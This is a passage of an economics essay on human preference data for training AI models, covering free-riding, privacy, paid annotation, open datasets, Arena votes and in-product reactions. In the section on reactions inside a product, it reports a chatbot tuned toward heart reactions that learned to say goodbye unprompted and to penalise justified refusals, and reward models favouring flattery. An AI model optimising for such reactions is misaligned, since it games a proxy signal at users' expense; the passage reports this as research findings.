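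Both local strategies had about 30% lower welfare than central optimisation. This percentage depends on how large a benefit the researchers assign to a working service, so the ranking is more informative. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the average cost per user is 1 under central optimisation and 3.7 under a local strategy. Welfare is then 9 and 6.3, a difference of 30%. If the benefit were 100, the same costs would give 99 and 96.3, a difference of less than 3%.

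Random contribution gave the most privacy, with about half the users disclosing nothing in a given round. The local strategies kept fewer people's data private, and Q-learning kept fewer private than aspiration learning. The local strategies also tended to collect more data than the service needed, the opposite of the shortage in Chessa and Loiseau's model. Users had no way to coordinate, so some contributed when others had already given enough.

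The strategies differed most in how they shared out the work:

- Central optimisation was unfair within a round, because it tended to pick users whose data was valuable at that moment. It was fair over time, because the simulation gave out values at random and everyone's turn came round. Bennati and colleagues warn that this might not hold if some users' data were regularly more valuable than others'.
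- Aspiration learning was fairer within a round but less fair over time. Small differences in what the programs learned built up, so some users ended up contributing much more than others.
- Q-learning did well on both measures. Its programs responded to the current situation as well as to the past, and came to behave alike.

The result for aspiration learning is surprising because Chasparis and colleagues showed that, in symmetric games, this method leads players to do well equally often. The simulations may have been too short for this to happen. With Bennati and colleagues' settings, the aspiration level moves one ten-thousandth of the way to the current payoff each round. Ignoring random noise, 5,000 rounds would close only about 39% of the gap, so a program's starting point could still affect its behaviour at the end.

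Bennati and colleagues recommend central optimisation for services that must not fail, such as preventing power cuts, and local strategies where privacy concerns might discourage people from taking part. They found the same trade-offs in both scenarios and concluded that the strategies cause them, not the particular service. Two scenarios are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as both use the same game and the same programs. An appendix to *Volunteers in the Smart City* shows that the strategies tended to perform worse as the range of possible values and costs widened, and that Q-learning's results varied most.

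### Larger groups

Most results barely changed with the number of users, because the threshold rose in proportion to it. The simulations therefore can't test the prediction that each person gives less as a group grows. Bennati and colleagues expect that more users would make success easier if the threshold were fixed, since there would be more potential contributors.

For self-interested people who decide independently, theory predicts the opposite. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) proved that when the threshold is fixed and identical people all contribute with the same probability, the chance of reaching the threshold falls as the group grows, even in the best such equilibrium. In one of their examples, the service needs six contributors and the cost of contributing is a fifth of what the service is worth to each person. Once the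 group has more than 22 members, nobody contributes. Additional users help only if they don't free-ride more as the group grows.

### Simulated users and real people

Bennati and colleagues wanted to know how well self-interested users perform compared with a central planner. Every contributor in their study is a program, and they say they didn't intend to model human behaviour accurately. They note that people's behaviour often doesn't match how much they say they value their privacy.

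People do worse at threshold games than the simulated users did. Alberti and Cartwright (2010) report in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* that groups in laboratory experiments typically reach the threshold 40% to 60% of the time. In their own experiment, 120 students played in groups of five for 25 rounds, with refunds if their group fell short. Groups succeeded least often when reaching the threshold took a substantial share of everyone's money but no single person was indispensable, which gave people both a reason to free-ride and the opportunity. The simulated users had no refunds, but they had thousands of rounds to learn, and some had first been trained in a way that favoured contributing.

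The study also leaves out much of what determines whether a person volunteers. It doesn't model drivers' curiosity about the project, their opinion of the company that runs it or their option to delete the app. It calculates privacy from the distance to the ends of a trip, but nobody asked the drivers in the Atlanta survey whether this measure matched their own concerns. Because the study compares ways of allocating contributions among users who are already taking part, it doesn't test who would take part or whether privacy concerns would stop them. It also can't establish how its trade-offs would apply to people who judge AI answers.

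Bennati later joined Pournaras, Ballandies and colleagues in a study of real people, *Collective Privacy Recovery* (2023). They recorded more than 27,000 real decisions to disclose data and compared what people shared of their own accord, for rewards, and when a system coordinated their choices to collect only as much data as a service needed. Coordination let people keep considerably more of their data private and reduced service providers' costs. This supports the idea that coordination can prevent unnecessary disclosure among people as well as programs, although the participants had already agreed to join an experiment on data sharing.

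## When preference data is a public good and when it is private property

In the models so far, everyone benefits from the result, whether or not they contributed. For preference data, this depends on who holds it. The data changes form on its way from contributor to user, and each form may or may not meet the two criteria for a public good.

| Form | Can many people use it without loss? | Can the holder keep others out? |
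|---|---|---|
| Judgements under an open licence | Yes | No |
| Judgements that a company keeps | Yes | Yes |
| A reward model that anyone can download | Yes | No |
| A reward model that a company keeps | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system that anyone can download | Yes | No |
| An AI system that a company runs as a service | Mostly, though each answer uses up computing time | Yes |

Two developers can train on the same 40,000 comparisons without making either model worse. But either developer may lose a commercial lead by sharing, which is why companies hold on to data they could share at almost no cost.

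Payment doesn't determine whether a judgement becomes a public good or private property. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA bought judgements from two vendors, whose 6,400 annotators lived in 77 countries and regions. They released the data under a licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially, so these paid annotators supplied a public good. ChatGPT users who click a thumbs-up supply private property, though they aren't paid for it.

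Some datasets are partly a public good and partly private property. The French government publishes compar:IA's data under an open licence, but the licence terms of many chatbots restrict how their answers may be used. According to *compar:IA*, people may analyse the answers of proprietary models and some downloadable ones but may not train on them. The project also drops any conversation in which a filter detects personal data, about 5% of the total, and gives only researchers access to the unfiltered version. Restricting access this way makes the data less of a public good but protects contributors' privacy better.

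### Free-riding on a private model

Keeping preference data private shuts out a company's rivals but doesn't end free-riding among its own users. Subscribers keep their access even if they never rate anything, so Chessa and Loiseau's model applies to them much as it would to readers of an open website.

Pham, in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, calls such services "subsidized club goods". In this account, programmers who once helped one another on public websites now do so indirectly, because AI companies can train on what happens when people use their coding tools. Nearly every user of a coding agent produces a useful record just by working, unless they have opted out of training. A user who never rates an answer may therefore still be contributing, so how often people rate answers is a poor measure of free-riding where companies learn from ordinary use.

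### What changes when developers pay

A company that earns money from a better model has a reason to buy the judgements that users don't volunteer. In the 100-user example without the extra privacy cost, volunteers supplied 10 units of ratings, while the efficient total was 100. Suppose a developer collects a share *s* of everything users gain from better answers, and pays contributors exactly what each contribution costs them. Leaving aside the contributors' own small benefit, the developer buys until its extra revenue, 100s/G, equals the extra cost, G/100. That gives

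G = 100√s

A developer that captures a quarter of the benefit buys 50 units. It would match the volunteers' 10 units if it captured only 1%, one user's share. If it has to pay everyone the same price per unit, a developer that captures a quarter buys only about 35 units, because each additional unit raises the price of all the others.

A developer may also buy judgements to win customers from a rival, which brings in revenue without making users as a group much better off. Two rivals may pay for nearly the same comparisons when one shared set could have served both, so private supply can be ample but still wasteful.

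Developers buy preference data. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgement at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. At $1 to $10 each, the $500,000 he gives for a smaller contract would buy 50,000 to 500,000 judgements. Mercor, a company that finds professionals to train and test AI models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports from a leaked financial document that about 91% of this came from developers of large AI models, and that roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the contractors who do the work. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts the annualised AI-training revenue of Handshake, a competitor, at nearly $1 billion, up from at most $10 million a year earlier.

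In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors had put in another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and that the company's network had more than five million experts. Only about 30,000 work in a given week, according to Mercor's own figure, reported in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

These revenues overstate what developers spend on preference data. 凤凰网 describes a shift away from simple ratings, which had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough for professional work. Developers now pay lawyers, writers and analysts to list in detail what good work must contain, and another AI model can then grade any number of answers against the list.

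Chinese developers pay even more for richer records. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how someone used an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. A friend at the AI developer DeepSeek advised the founder of one profitable app to sell data instead of making products. The company holding the records gets the money from such a sale, so a high price gives its users no reason to supply more data.

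### Why open data is scarce

Nobody can charge for a dataset that anyone may copy, so developers have no reason to buy judgements if the resulting data will be open. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly available model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. Buyers often can't publish the data anyway, because vendors' standard contracts tend to forbid it.

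The table lists some of the largest open collections of human judgements. The sizes of the two oldest come from *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a study that trained on both. The count for compar:IA comes from *What Wins a Vote?*, which used the July 2026 release.

| Dataset | Size | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford SHP | 385,800 comparisons | Comments on Reddit |
| Community Alignment (Meta) | 233,319 comparisons | AI answers chosen to differ in values |
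| compar:IA (French government) | About 208,000 reactions | Answers from at least 119 models |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | About 170,000 comparisons | AI answers from 2022 or earlier |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA) | 40,476 comparisons, each by three to five people | Answers from 17 models |

The largest set consists of Reddit users' votes on one another's comments and contains no AI answers. *What Wins a Vote?* reduces the compar:IA total to 137,293 by excluding ties and conversations in other languages. Lambert counts only data that developers released for their models, so he calls the HelpSteer series the largest recent human preference data.

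Open data also loses value with age, because training new models requires new comparisons. HH-RLHF, for example, contains responses from models that Wang and colleagues already considered weak in 2025. Maintaining a supply of useful open data therefore means paying for new comparisons repeatedly.

The open dataset HelpSteer3-Preference contains at least 121,000 separate judgements, which would cost roughly $120,000 to $1.2 million at Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 each. Mercor's contractors received around $400 million in six months. If only 1% of that paid for comparing answers, it would be more than three times the higher estimate for the open dataset.

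Some organisations make open datasets and benefit from them without selling the data. NVIDIA sells the chips that other companies use to train their models, so it plausibly gains when more companies can train models. The French government wants models that work well in French, and funds compar:IA as a public good. Volunteers built another open dataset, OpenAssistant.

### What would count as under-provision

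Economists had a theory of shared evaluations well before chatbots. *The Market for Evaluations* (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) studied people deciding whether to try a product, such as a film, or wait for someone else's opinion. In one example, two people each gain 10 from a good product and lose 12 from a bad one, and the product is equally likely to be either. Whoever tries it first can expect to lose 1 on average. The person who waits can expect to gain 5, because they can skip a bad product. Together they would be 4 better off if one went first, but each prefers to wait, so neither tries it. Any payment between 1 and 5 from the person who waits to the person who goes first would solve the problem.

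The wrong person may also go first. Suppose the second person instead gains 40 from a good product and loses 20 from a bad one. That person expects to gain 10 from trying it, so they try it unprompted, and the pair is 15 better off in total. The pair would be 19 better off if the person with less at stake tried it first. Having the most willing volunteer go first therefore does not always leave the group best off.

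Avery and colleagues propose a broker who pays early evaluators and charges those who benefit. They prove that a scheme that always reaches the best outcome can have any two of the following features, but not all three: it pays everyone the same price for the same action, balances its budget and leaves everyone willing to take part. Some of their schemes also rely on excluding people who refuse to pay, which is possible for a password-protected site but not for an open dataset.

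The main burden of rating something is often having to try it first, when it may turn out to be bad. A chatbot user has already read the answer, so giving a thumbs-up takes only a click and discloses only what the click reveals. Users are therefore less likely to under-provide thumbs-up ratings than comparisons that require reading a second answer.

In either case, a low response rate doesn't prove that people provide too few ratings, because further ratings may be worth less than they cost. Suppose a chatbot's users together value *N* ratings at $500,000 × ln N, and each rating costs the person who gives it 50 cents in time and privacy. One more rating is worth about $500,000/N, which is more than 50 cents until there are a million ratings. If the chatbot has written 100 million answers, the efficient response rate is 1%. There would be too few ratings at a rate of 0.1%, where one more is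 worth $5, and too many at 3%, where one more is worth about 17 cents.

Nobody knows these figures for a real chatbot, but there are clues. A developer that pays $1 or more for a comparison presumably expects it to be worth at least that. For a user who has just read two answers, choosing between them probably takes much less than a dollar's worth of effort. The user's choice is usually less informative than a paid annotator's, since nobody checks it against other opinions or asks for a reason. If it were equally informative, each missing click would forgo more value than the effort it saved. Developers can also misjudge the data they buy. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reaches a final model, and 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers have begun to train models with and without a vendor's data to see whether the data is worth its price.

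HelpSteer3-Preference provides the clearest sign of a shortage of open data. Reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on it scored about 10 percentage points higher than the best earlier ones on two standard tests. That is a large gain for perhaps a million dollars, and every developer can use the data. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from other differences between the reward models, but it suggests that more open human judgements were still well worth their cost in 2025.

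### AI feedback as a substitute

An AI model can also do the judging, for less than a cent per comparison by Lambert's estimate. Suppose the developer of the chatbot with 100 million answers adds AI judgements as useful as 800,000 human ratings. Only 200,000 human ratings are then worth 50 cents each, and the efficient response rate drops from 1% to 0.2%. A response rate that was too low before might now be high enough.

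Open projects already use AI judgements as a substitute for human ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five open preference datasets used to train many open models. In one of them, UltraFeedback, all the judgements come from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms can limit the commercial use of such data.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisier and AI judgements are more biased. Noise averages out across people, so if each of 11 people independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if an AI judge favours long answers, repeating the comparison 11 times won't remove that bias. He reports that on broad tests the best results come from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI model.

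Human judgements seem hardest to replace where people's values differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, and the researchers had selected three of the four to reflect different values. They also gave the requests to 21 AI models, whose answers in English leaned so consistently towards secular and individualist values that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. This is evidence about how models write rather than how they judge, but a model that judged with the same leanings would pass them on to models trained on its judgements.

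More human votes alone would not have corrected the problem, because people can only vote for the answers they are shown. When the researchers instructed a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The value of a vote therefore depends on the answers offered, and thousands of extra votes between similar answers may add very little.

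Specialist knowledge is the other thing developers still pay people for. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that the companies with the strongest models were still hiring experts to judge answers, and the revenues of Mercor and Handshake show that demand has since grown.

### Will AI discourage the people it learns from?

*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) concludes that volunteers would not stop contributing altogether if AI took over part of the work. The paper bases this on a model of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free.

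In the model, a question goes to one contributor chosen at random. An answer from anyone is worth αV to every contributor, and whoever writes it also gets a personal reward *u*, such as reputation. Answering costs C + c_i, where *C* is the same for everyone and c_i varies between people. If the contributor declines, the question passes to someone else after a delay, which reduces the value of any eventual answer by a factor δ (delta). Contributors answer if their c_i is below a threshold ĉ, at which answering and waiting are equally attractive:

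αV + u − (C + ĉ) = δ × F / (1 − (1 − F)δ) × αV

*F* is the chance that the next contributor will answer. The right-hand side is the value of free-riding by leaving the question to others in the queue.

Suppose that an answer is worth $10 to each contributor, *C* is $2, *u* is zero, c_i is spread evenly between $0 and $20, and a delay reduces the value by 10%. The threshold is then about $2.60. If an AI model takes over every question with a c_i below $2, the threshold rises to about $3.69. The remaining questions are harder, so others are less likely to step in and waiting becomes less attractive. Contributors accept work that they would previously have left to others, and people and AI together answer more than people did alone.

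Gans concludes that AI is unlikely to run short of training data in this way. But by the same equation, the chance that a given contributor answers always falls, in this example from 13% to 8%. The answers people do give are to harder questions. That may be a good trade for programming, where an AI model can answer easy questions correctly. It is less reassuring for preference data, where an AI model's judgement of an easy case only repeats what it has already learned about people's tastes.

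In the example, offering $1 per answer raises the threshold by only about 43 cents, because each contributor knows that the payment will make others more likely to answer too. Gans finds that a developer would decline to pay for some answers that are worth more than they cost.

The model suits a project with a common queue of tasks, such as OpenAssistant, better than it suits a chatbot. Only the user can rate a private conversation, so they can't wait for someone else to do it. Gans also warns that people may lose their motivation if they resent working for commercial AI companies, and that a website may close if it loses too many visitors. Stack Overflow has since lost most of its new questions. Gans cites an estimate that ChatGPT's launch reduced them by 16%, whereas Pham cites a fall of about 78% in the year to late 2025. A result about how people respond to each question gives little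 reason to expect a site with so few questions to survive.

Pham thinks people may be producing more knowledge despite this decline, but the records now go to AI companies instead of a public archive, and the public benefits only while those companies sell access cheaply. A company could replace a $200 monthly plan with a $100,000 package for employers who want to automate jobs. Pham calls this a "quasi-enclosure", after the fencing-off of common land. The term fits Stack Overflow better than preference data, most of which was never open. But the public benefit from chatbot ratings is just as vulnerable to a change in terms. Today's ratings will help other users only as long as the company keeps serving them, while anyone who has downloaded HelpSteer3-Preference can keep using it whatever NVIDIA decides.

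## Who gives feedback without being paid

The model predicts that people will supply too few unpaid ratings, and that most will come from those who lose little or gain a lot by rating. A proper test would need a count of everyone who had the chance to rate an answer, including those who didn't rate it. Records from a volunteer project, a voting website and a company that trained an AI model on its users' reactions all lack that count.

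### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant set out in 2023 to build an open alternative to ChatGPT with volunteers. It split the writing, labelling and ranking into small tasks so that it could keep the work of volunteers who soon left. Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. But Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of power users supplied a significant share of the data, so the typical volunteer probably completed far fewer.

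Even rating a reply took some work, because the guidelines told volunteers to read every reply, check the facts and ignore their personal beliefs.

Volunteers wrote so many opening requests for conversations that the project held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 are single requests still waiting in that lottery, and only 10,968 are complete. Volunteers seem to have chosen the easiest way to contribute, although many said they most enjoyed replying as the assistant, which was the most demanding task.

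Volunteers earned more leaderboard points for harder tasks. Many of the points for a reply came later, if other volunteers ranked it highly, and volunteers could lose points for spam. Some volunteers shirked even though they weren't paid, by pasting in answers from ChatGPT, and the project banned those it caught. They may have wanted the points, but Kilcher and colleagues don't establish their motive.

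The project also announced a survey on its Discord chat server, and 270 people answered, about 2% of all contributors. Of these, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education, knowledge of AI and reasons for contributing varied widely. About 41% had never contributed to a community project before. About 62% found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, 41% found them repetitive, and over 95% were glad they had contributed. People who tried the site once and left were unlikely to see the survey, so it is little help in explaining why people stopped.

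Kilcher and colleagues chart the growth of OpenAssistant's Discord server and the views of YouTube videos about the project, but they don't count the people who heard about it and gave nothing. Publicity clearly drew contributors, who arrived in large numbers when videos about the project appeared. Spanish was the dataset's second main language, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to promotion by prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community. Many people who contributed nothing had presumably never heard of OpenAssistant, so it isn't useful to call them free-riders.

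The project closed in October 2023. Willison writes in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the project's leaders considered it a success because other teams had trained models on the data, but they could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and moderation. LAION, which hosted the project, published a final version of the dataset. One person recalls, in a note in the Open-Assistant code repository, that many contributors had lost interest and left after doing a lot of work.

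In Chessa and Loiseau's model, contributions simply add up. The model leaves out the work of running servers and removing spam, which fell on a small team at OpenAssistant and ended the project.

### Arena's votes

Arena is a website where anyone can use leading AI models for free. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena until January 2026. In its Battle mode, which works much like compar:IA, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into a public ranking of AI models.

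In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported that the site had hosted over 700 million conversations, collected over 82 million votes and drawn over 10 million visitors a month. That is about 12 votes per 100 conversations, but these totals don't show what share of users vote. If 100 people had seven conversations each and cast 82 votes in total, the votes could have come from 82 people who voted once or from two people who voted 41 times each.

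The conversations also include many in which visitors could not vote. Arena's *FAQ* describes a Direct mode, in which a visitor talks to a single model and has nothing to compare. If half of all conversations took place in Direct mode, the other half would have about 23 votes per 100.

Repeat voting is common. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from April to July 2025, when a redesigned site began to let visitors continue a conversation after voting and then vote again. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, so sessions with at least one vote averaged 1.4 votes, and one session had 118. The number of sessions would still overstate the number of people, since the same person can come back every day.

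The number of battles would be a better basis for comparison, because every battle offers the chance to vote. In April 2025, Arena reported over 3 million votes and "tens of millions" of battles. Depending on the exact figures, people voted in somewhere between 3% and 20% of battles. This is much higher than the rate of reactions inside a product, but people visit Arena specifically to compare models.

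In June 2025, LMArena wrote that votes came from "intrinsic motivation", because it offered no payment or other external incentive. Free access to leading models, including some unreleased ones, explains why people visit the site, but it doesn't explain why they vote, since they get access either way.

Voting does bring one immediate reward. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors who want to know which model wrote the better answer have to vote first. Because voters get this private benefit, Arena's votes are weak evidence that people will contribute to a public good when they get nothing in return.

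### What happens to the votes

The ranking that voters produce is a public good because anyone can read it, but most of the data behind it is unpublished. Arena publishes a portion, including 140,000 conversations from 2025. Its FAQ lists privacy as one reason for not releasing full conversation logs, although the 2025 dataset did include full conversations.

Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers that test unreleased models on the site receive conversation data to help improve them, after software removes personal details. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company share users' requests, votes and other personal information with developers for use in their products. Under the same policy, Arena can also publish what users type, and it tells them not to enter anything they wouldn't want the public to see.

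Arena also sells analyses based on its users' judgements. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that this service began in September 2025 and by June 2026 was bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year, based on current use. Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor and other companies that supply paid human judgements. Developers evidently value highly the judgements that volunteers give for free.

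In April 2025, the paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* disputed that Arena treated developers equally. According to the news story *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, a group of competitors wrote it and alleged that Arena's partnerships with selected companies had helped those companies game the ranking. LMArena strongly denied this.

Private testing could give a developer an advantage in two ways. First, a developer that could publish only its highest score would benefit from luck. If it tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Second, the developer could learn what Arena's voters like from the scores and the shared conversations. That would make voters like the model more and raise its ranking, but it might not improve the model for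 people who use it elsewhere.

LMArena addressed some of these concerns in a June 2025 post that didn't name the paper. The company said that it tried to meet every request for testing, that large developers appeared often because they released many models, and that over 40% of battles included an open model. It also said that about 70% of users' requests each month were new, so no model could prepare for them. On the technology podcast Latent Space, Arena compared the public ranking to a charity and said that no developer can pay to get a model on or off it.

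Developers can learn voters' tastes even when new requests prevent their models from memorising answers. The 2026 policy deals better with lucky scores, because it allows every developer to test several versions and treats a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. But a developer with the staff to test many versions and study the results can still benefit more from the same volunteers' votes than a small developer can.

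### Reactions inside a product

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes react to very few of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can press and hold an answer and choose a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. This is again a share of messages, not of people, so it could mean that one user in ten gives a heart to 1% of the messages they receive, or that one in a hundred gives a heart to 10%.

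Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and help with personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation on a warm note. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. They used a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts.

They then tuned three versions of the chatbot for helpfulness and safety, each with a different weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million requests from real users.

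| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The third version sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and in one case did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. This version's helpfulness score also fell by 16%. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

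The problem is that a reaction depends on two separate things:

P(reaction) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user reacts, if they like it)

Suppose that 80% of users like a clarifying question, but only 1 in 2,000 of those users reacts to it. Then 0.04% of such questions get a reaction. If 60% like a cheerful goodbye and 1 in 500 of them reacts, 0.12% of goodbyes get a reaction. A reward model trained on reactions would rate the goodbye three times as likely to please, although fewer people like it. Collecting ten times as many reactions from people with the same habits would increase the model's confidence in this incorrect ranking.

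*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar distortions in user feedback on Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful questions before it, so a reward model trained on thumbs came to prefer long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied so much between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict reactions from the type without judging the answer.

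Because of these problems, Nie and colleagues relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. They used predicted thumbs-up reactions only as an extra score when choosing training examples, and didn't tune the characters directly towards them. In Chessa and Loiseau's model, every contribution is equally useful, but here the missing ratings differ systematically from the ones people give. A developer would gain more from a few ratings of ordinary mid-conversation answers than from many more heart reactions to goodbyes.

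### Feedback that helps the person who gives it

Free-riding should matter much less when feedback mainly benefits the person giving it. Someone who tells a chatbot that its summary missed the main point may get a better one seconds later. If people rarely give even this kind of feedback, something other than free-riding must be stopping them.

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 38,992, or about 3.8%, contained feedback from the user. Much of that feedback was vague, such as "wrong". Some of the other conversations presumably needed no correction, so the 3.8% doesn't measure the share of problems that people reported.

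To find out what stops people, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users for half an hour each. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research, and five had little experience of this. The researchers analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, and identified four barriers to good feedback:

- **Common ground.** The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts again or gives up instead of correcting it.
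- **Verifiability.** The chatbot makes things up, and users in a hurry don't check its answers closely enough to correct them.
- **Communication.** The chatbot rarely asks what the user means, and the user struggles to put the problem into words.
- **Informativeness.** The chatbot does too much or too little, and the user gives too little detail to put it right.

People described effort, frustration and difficulty expressing themselves. One said, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it". Several of the inexperienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback. None of these four reasons is free-riding.

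The interviews covered conversations that had gone wrong and how people tried to fix them, so free-riding was unlikely to come up. It may still play a part when someone ignores a thumbs-up button. But the interviews show that people hold back feedback even when giving it would benefit them, so it is risky to treat a low rating rate as evidence of free-riding.

In a second study, Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete tasks with both ChatGPT and a version designed to lower the four barriers. People gave more frequent and better feedback with the new design. It made feedback easier to give but didn't change how many other people would benefit from it, so the interface caused at least part of the shortage.

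### Comparing the records with the predictions

Effort and free-riding can both explain the same missing feedback. A user who skips a click to save effort is also free-riding if the click, like the $6 doctor review, would be worth more to everyone together than the effort it takes. A user who has never noticed the button hasn't chosen to skip it.

The same observation can therefore have several explanations, as the table shows.

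| Pattern | How free-riding could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Users react to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages | Each reaction mainly helps other people | A hidden menu, or answers that prompt no strong feeling |
| A few volunteers did much of OpenAssistant's work | They had lower costs or gained more from an open model | Enjoyment, spare time or competition for points |
| OpenAssistant got far more requests than it could continue | A request takes less effort than a good reply | Curiosity, or limits on how many conversations ran at once |
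| OpenAssistant's volunteers drifted away | Others' work made one more contribution less valuable | Boredom, or better chatbots elsewhere |
| Hearts cluster around friendly goodbyes | The basic model gives no reason for this | People use hearts to say thank you |

The first prediction, that people give too little feedback in total, remains untested. A reaction rate of 0.1% might still be above the efficient rate. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because there were enough of them to train on. Their difficulty was with which answers people reacted to, and more reactions of the same kind would not have solved it. OpenAssistant had a more visible shortage, with tens of thousands of requests waiting for a reply, but nobody knows how many of those replies would have been worth the effort.

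The evidence fits the second prediction, that people with low costs or high benefits give more, but so would almost any pattern of giving. In the 100-user example, each person gives 1/(cG), where *c* reflects their cost of contributing. If one volunteer gives 50 times as much as another, the model fits as long as the first volunteer's *c* is set to a fiftieth of the second's. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure people's costs and benefits separately from how much they give. OpenAssistant's survey can't provide this test because it covers only contributors. It would also need answers from similar people who knew about the project but didn't contribute.

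Using Meta's data, Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The heart and thumbs-up results fit the idea that people who get more from a chatbot contribute more. But a thumbs-down is also a contribution, and people who expect to leave have little to gain from improving the chatbot. If self-interest drove ratings, they should rarely complain. Some may have complained while still hoping for better answers and left when none came. A simpler explanation is that many people click to express how they feel about an answer, without thinking about how the click will affect the next model.

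## Whether privacy costs explain the missing contributions

Privacy can explain missing ratings only if a rating reveals something people would rather keep to themselves and they hold back for that reason. People who click a heart on impulse are probably not thinking about what the click reveals, but someone who has just received advice about a debt or an illness might be.

### What a judgement reveals

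The request is often the most revealing part of a preference record. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that requests in *HH-RLHF*, Anthropic's open dataset, can resemble real questions about health, law or money. One of its examples begins with a person who has been struggling with sleep. Anyone who reads that request learns about the sleep problem, whichever answer the person preferred.

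When the text is already public, the only private information is the annotator's choice. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of annotators comparing machine-written summaries of public Reddit posts. A preference between two summaries is rarely sensitive, but a preference between two answers about a divisive political question could reveal someone's beliefs or the group they belong to, which Jiang and colleagues warn could lead to harassment or discrimination at work.

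They propose a way to limit what training can reveal about a choice. Suppose an outsider knows the request and both answers, A and B, and wants to find out which one a contributor preferred. Training satisfies ε-preference privacy if, for every possible result,

P(result if the contributor preferred A) ≤ e^ε × P(result if the contributor preferred B)

and the same holds with A and B swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If the outsider starts with even odds, an ε of 1 means that the result can make them at most 73% sure of the choice, and an ε of 0.1 at most 52.5% sure. The limits add up when training uses the same choice more than once, so two passes with an ε of 0.5 each have a combined ε of 1.

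A pattern of choices can reveal much more than a single choice. Suppose 60% of a policy's supporters and 40% of its opponents prefer the first of two answers about it. An outsider who starts with even odds and sees someone pick the first answer can be only 60% sure that the person is a supporter. But the median annotator for the Community Alignment dataset made 67 comparisons. If all 67 were as informative as this one and the annotator picked the answer supporters tend to prefer 40 times, the outsider could be more than 99% sure. This is an extreme case, because real comparisons cover many subjects and most reveal little about any one opinion.

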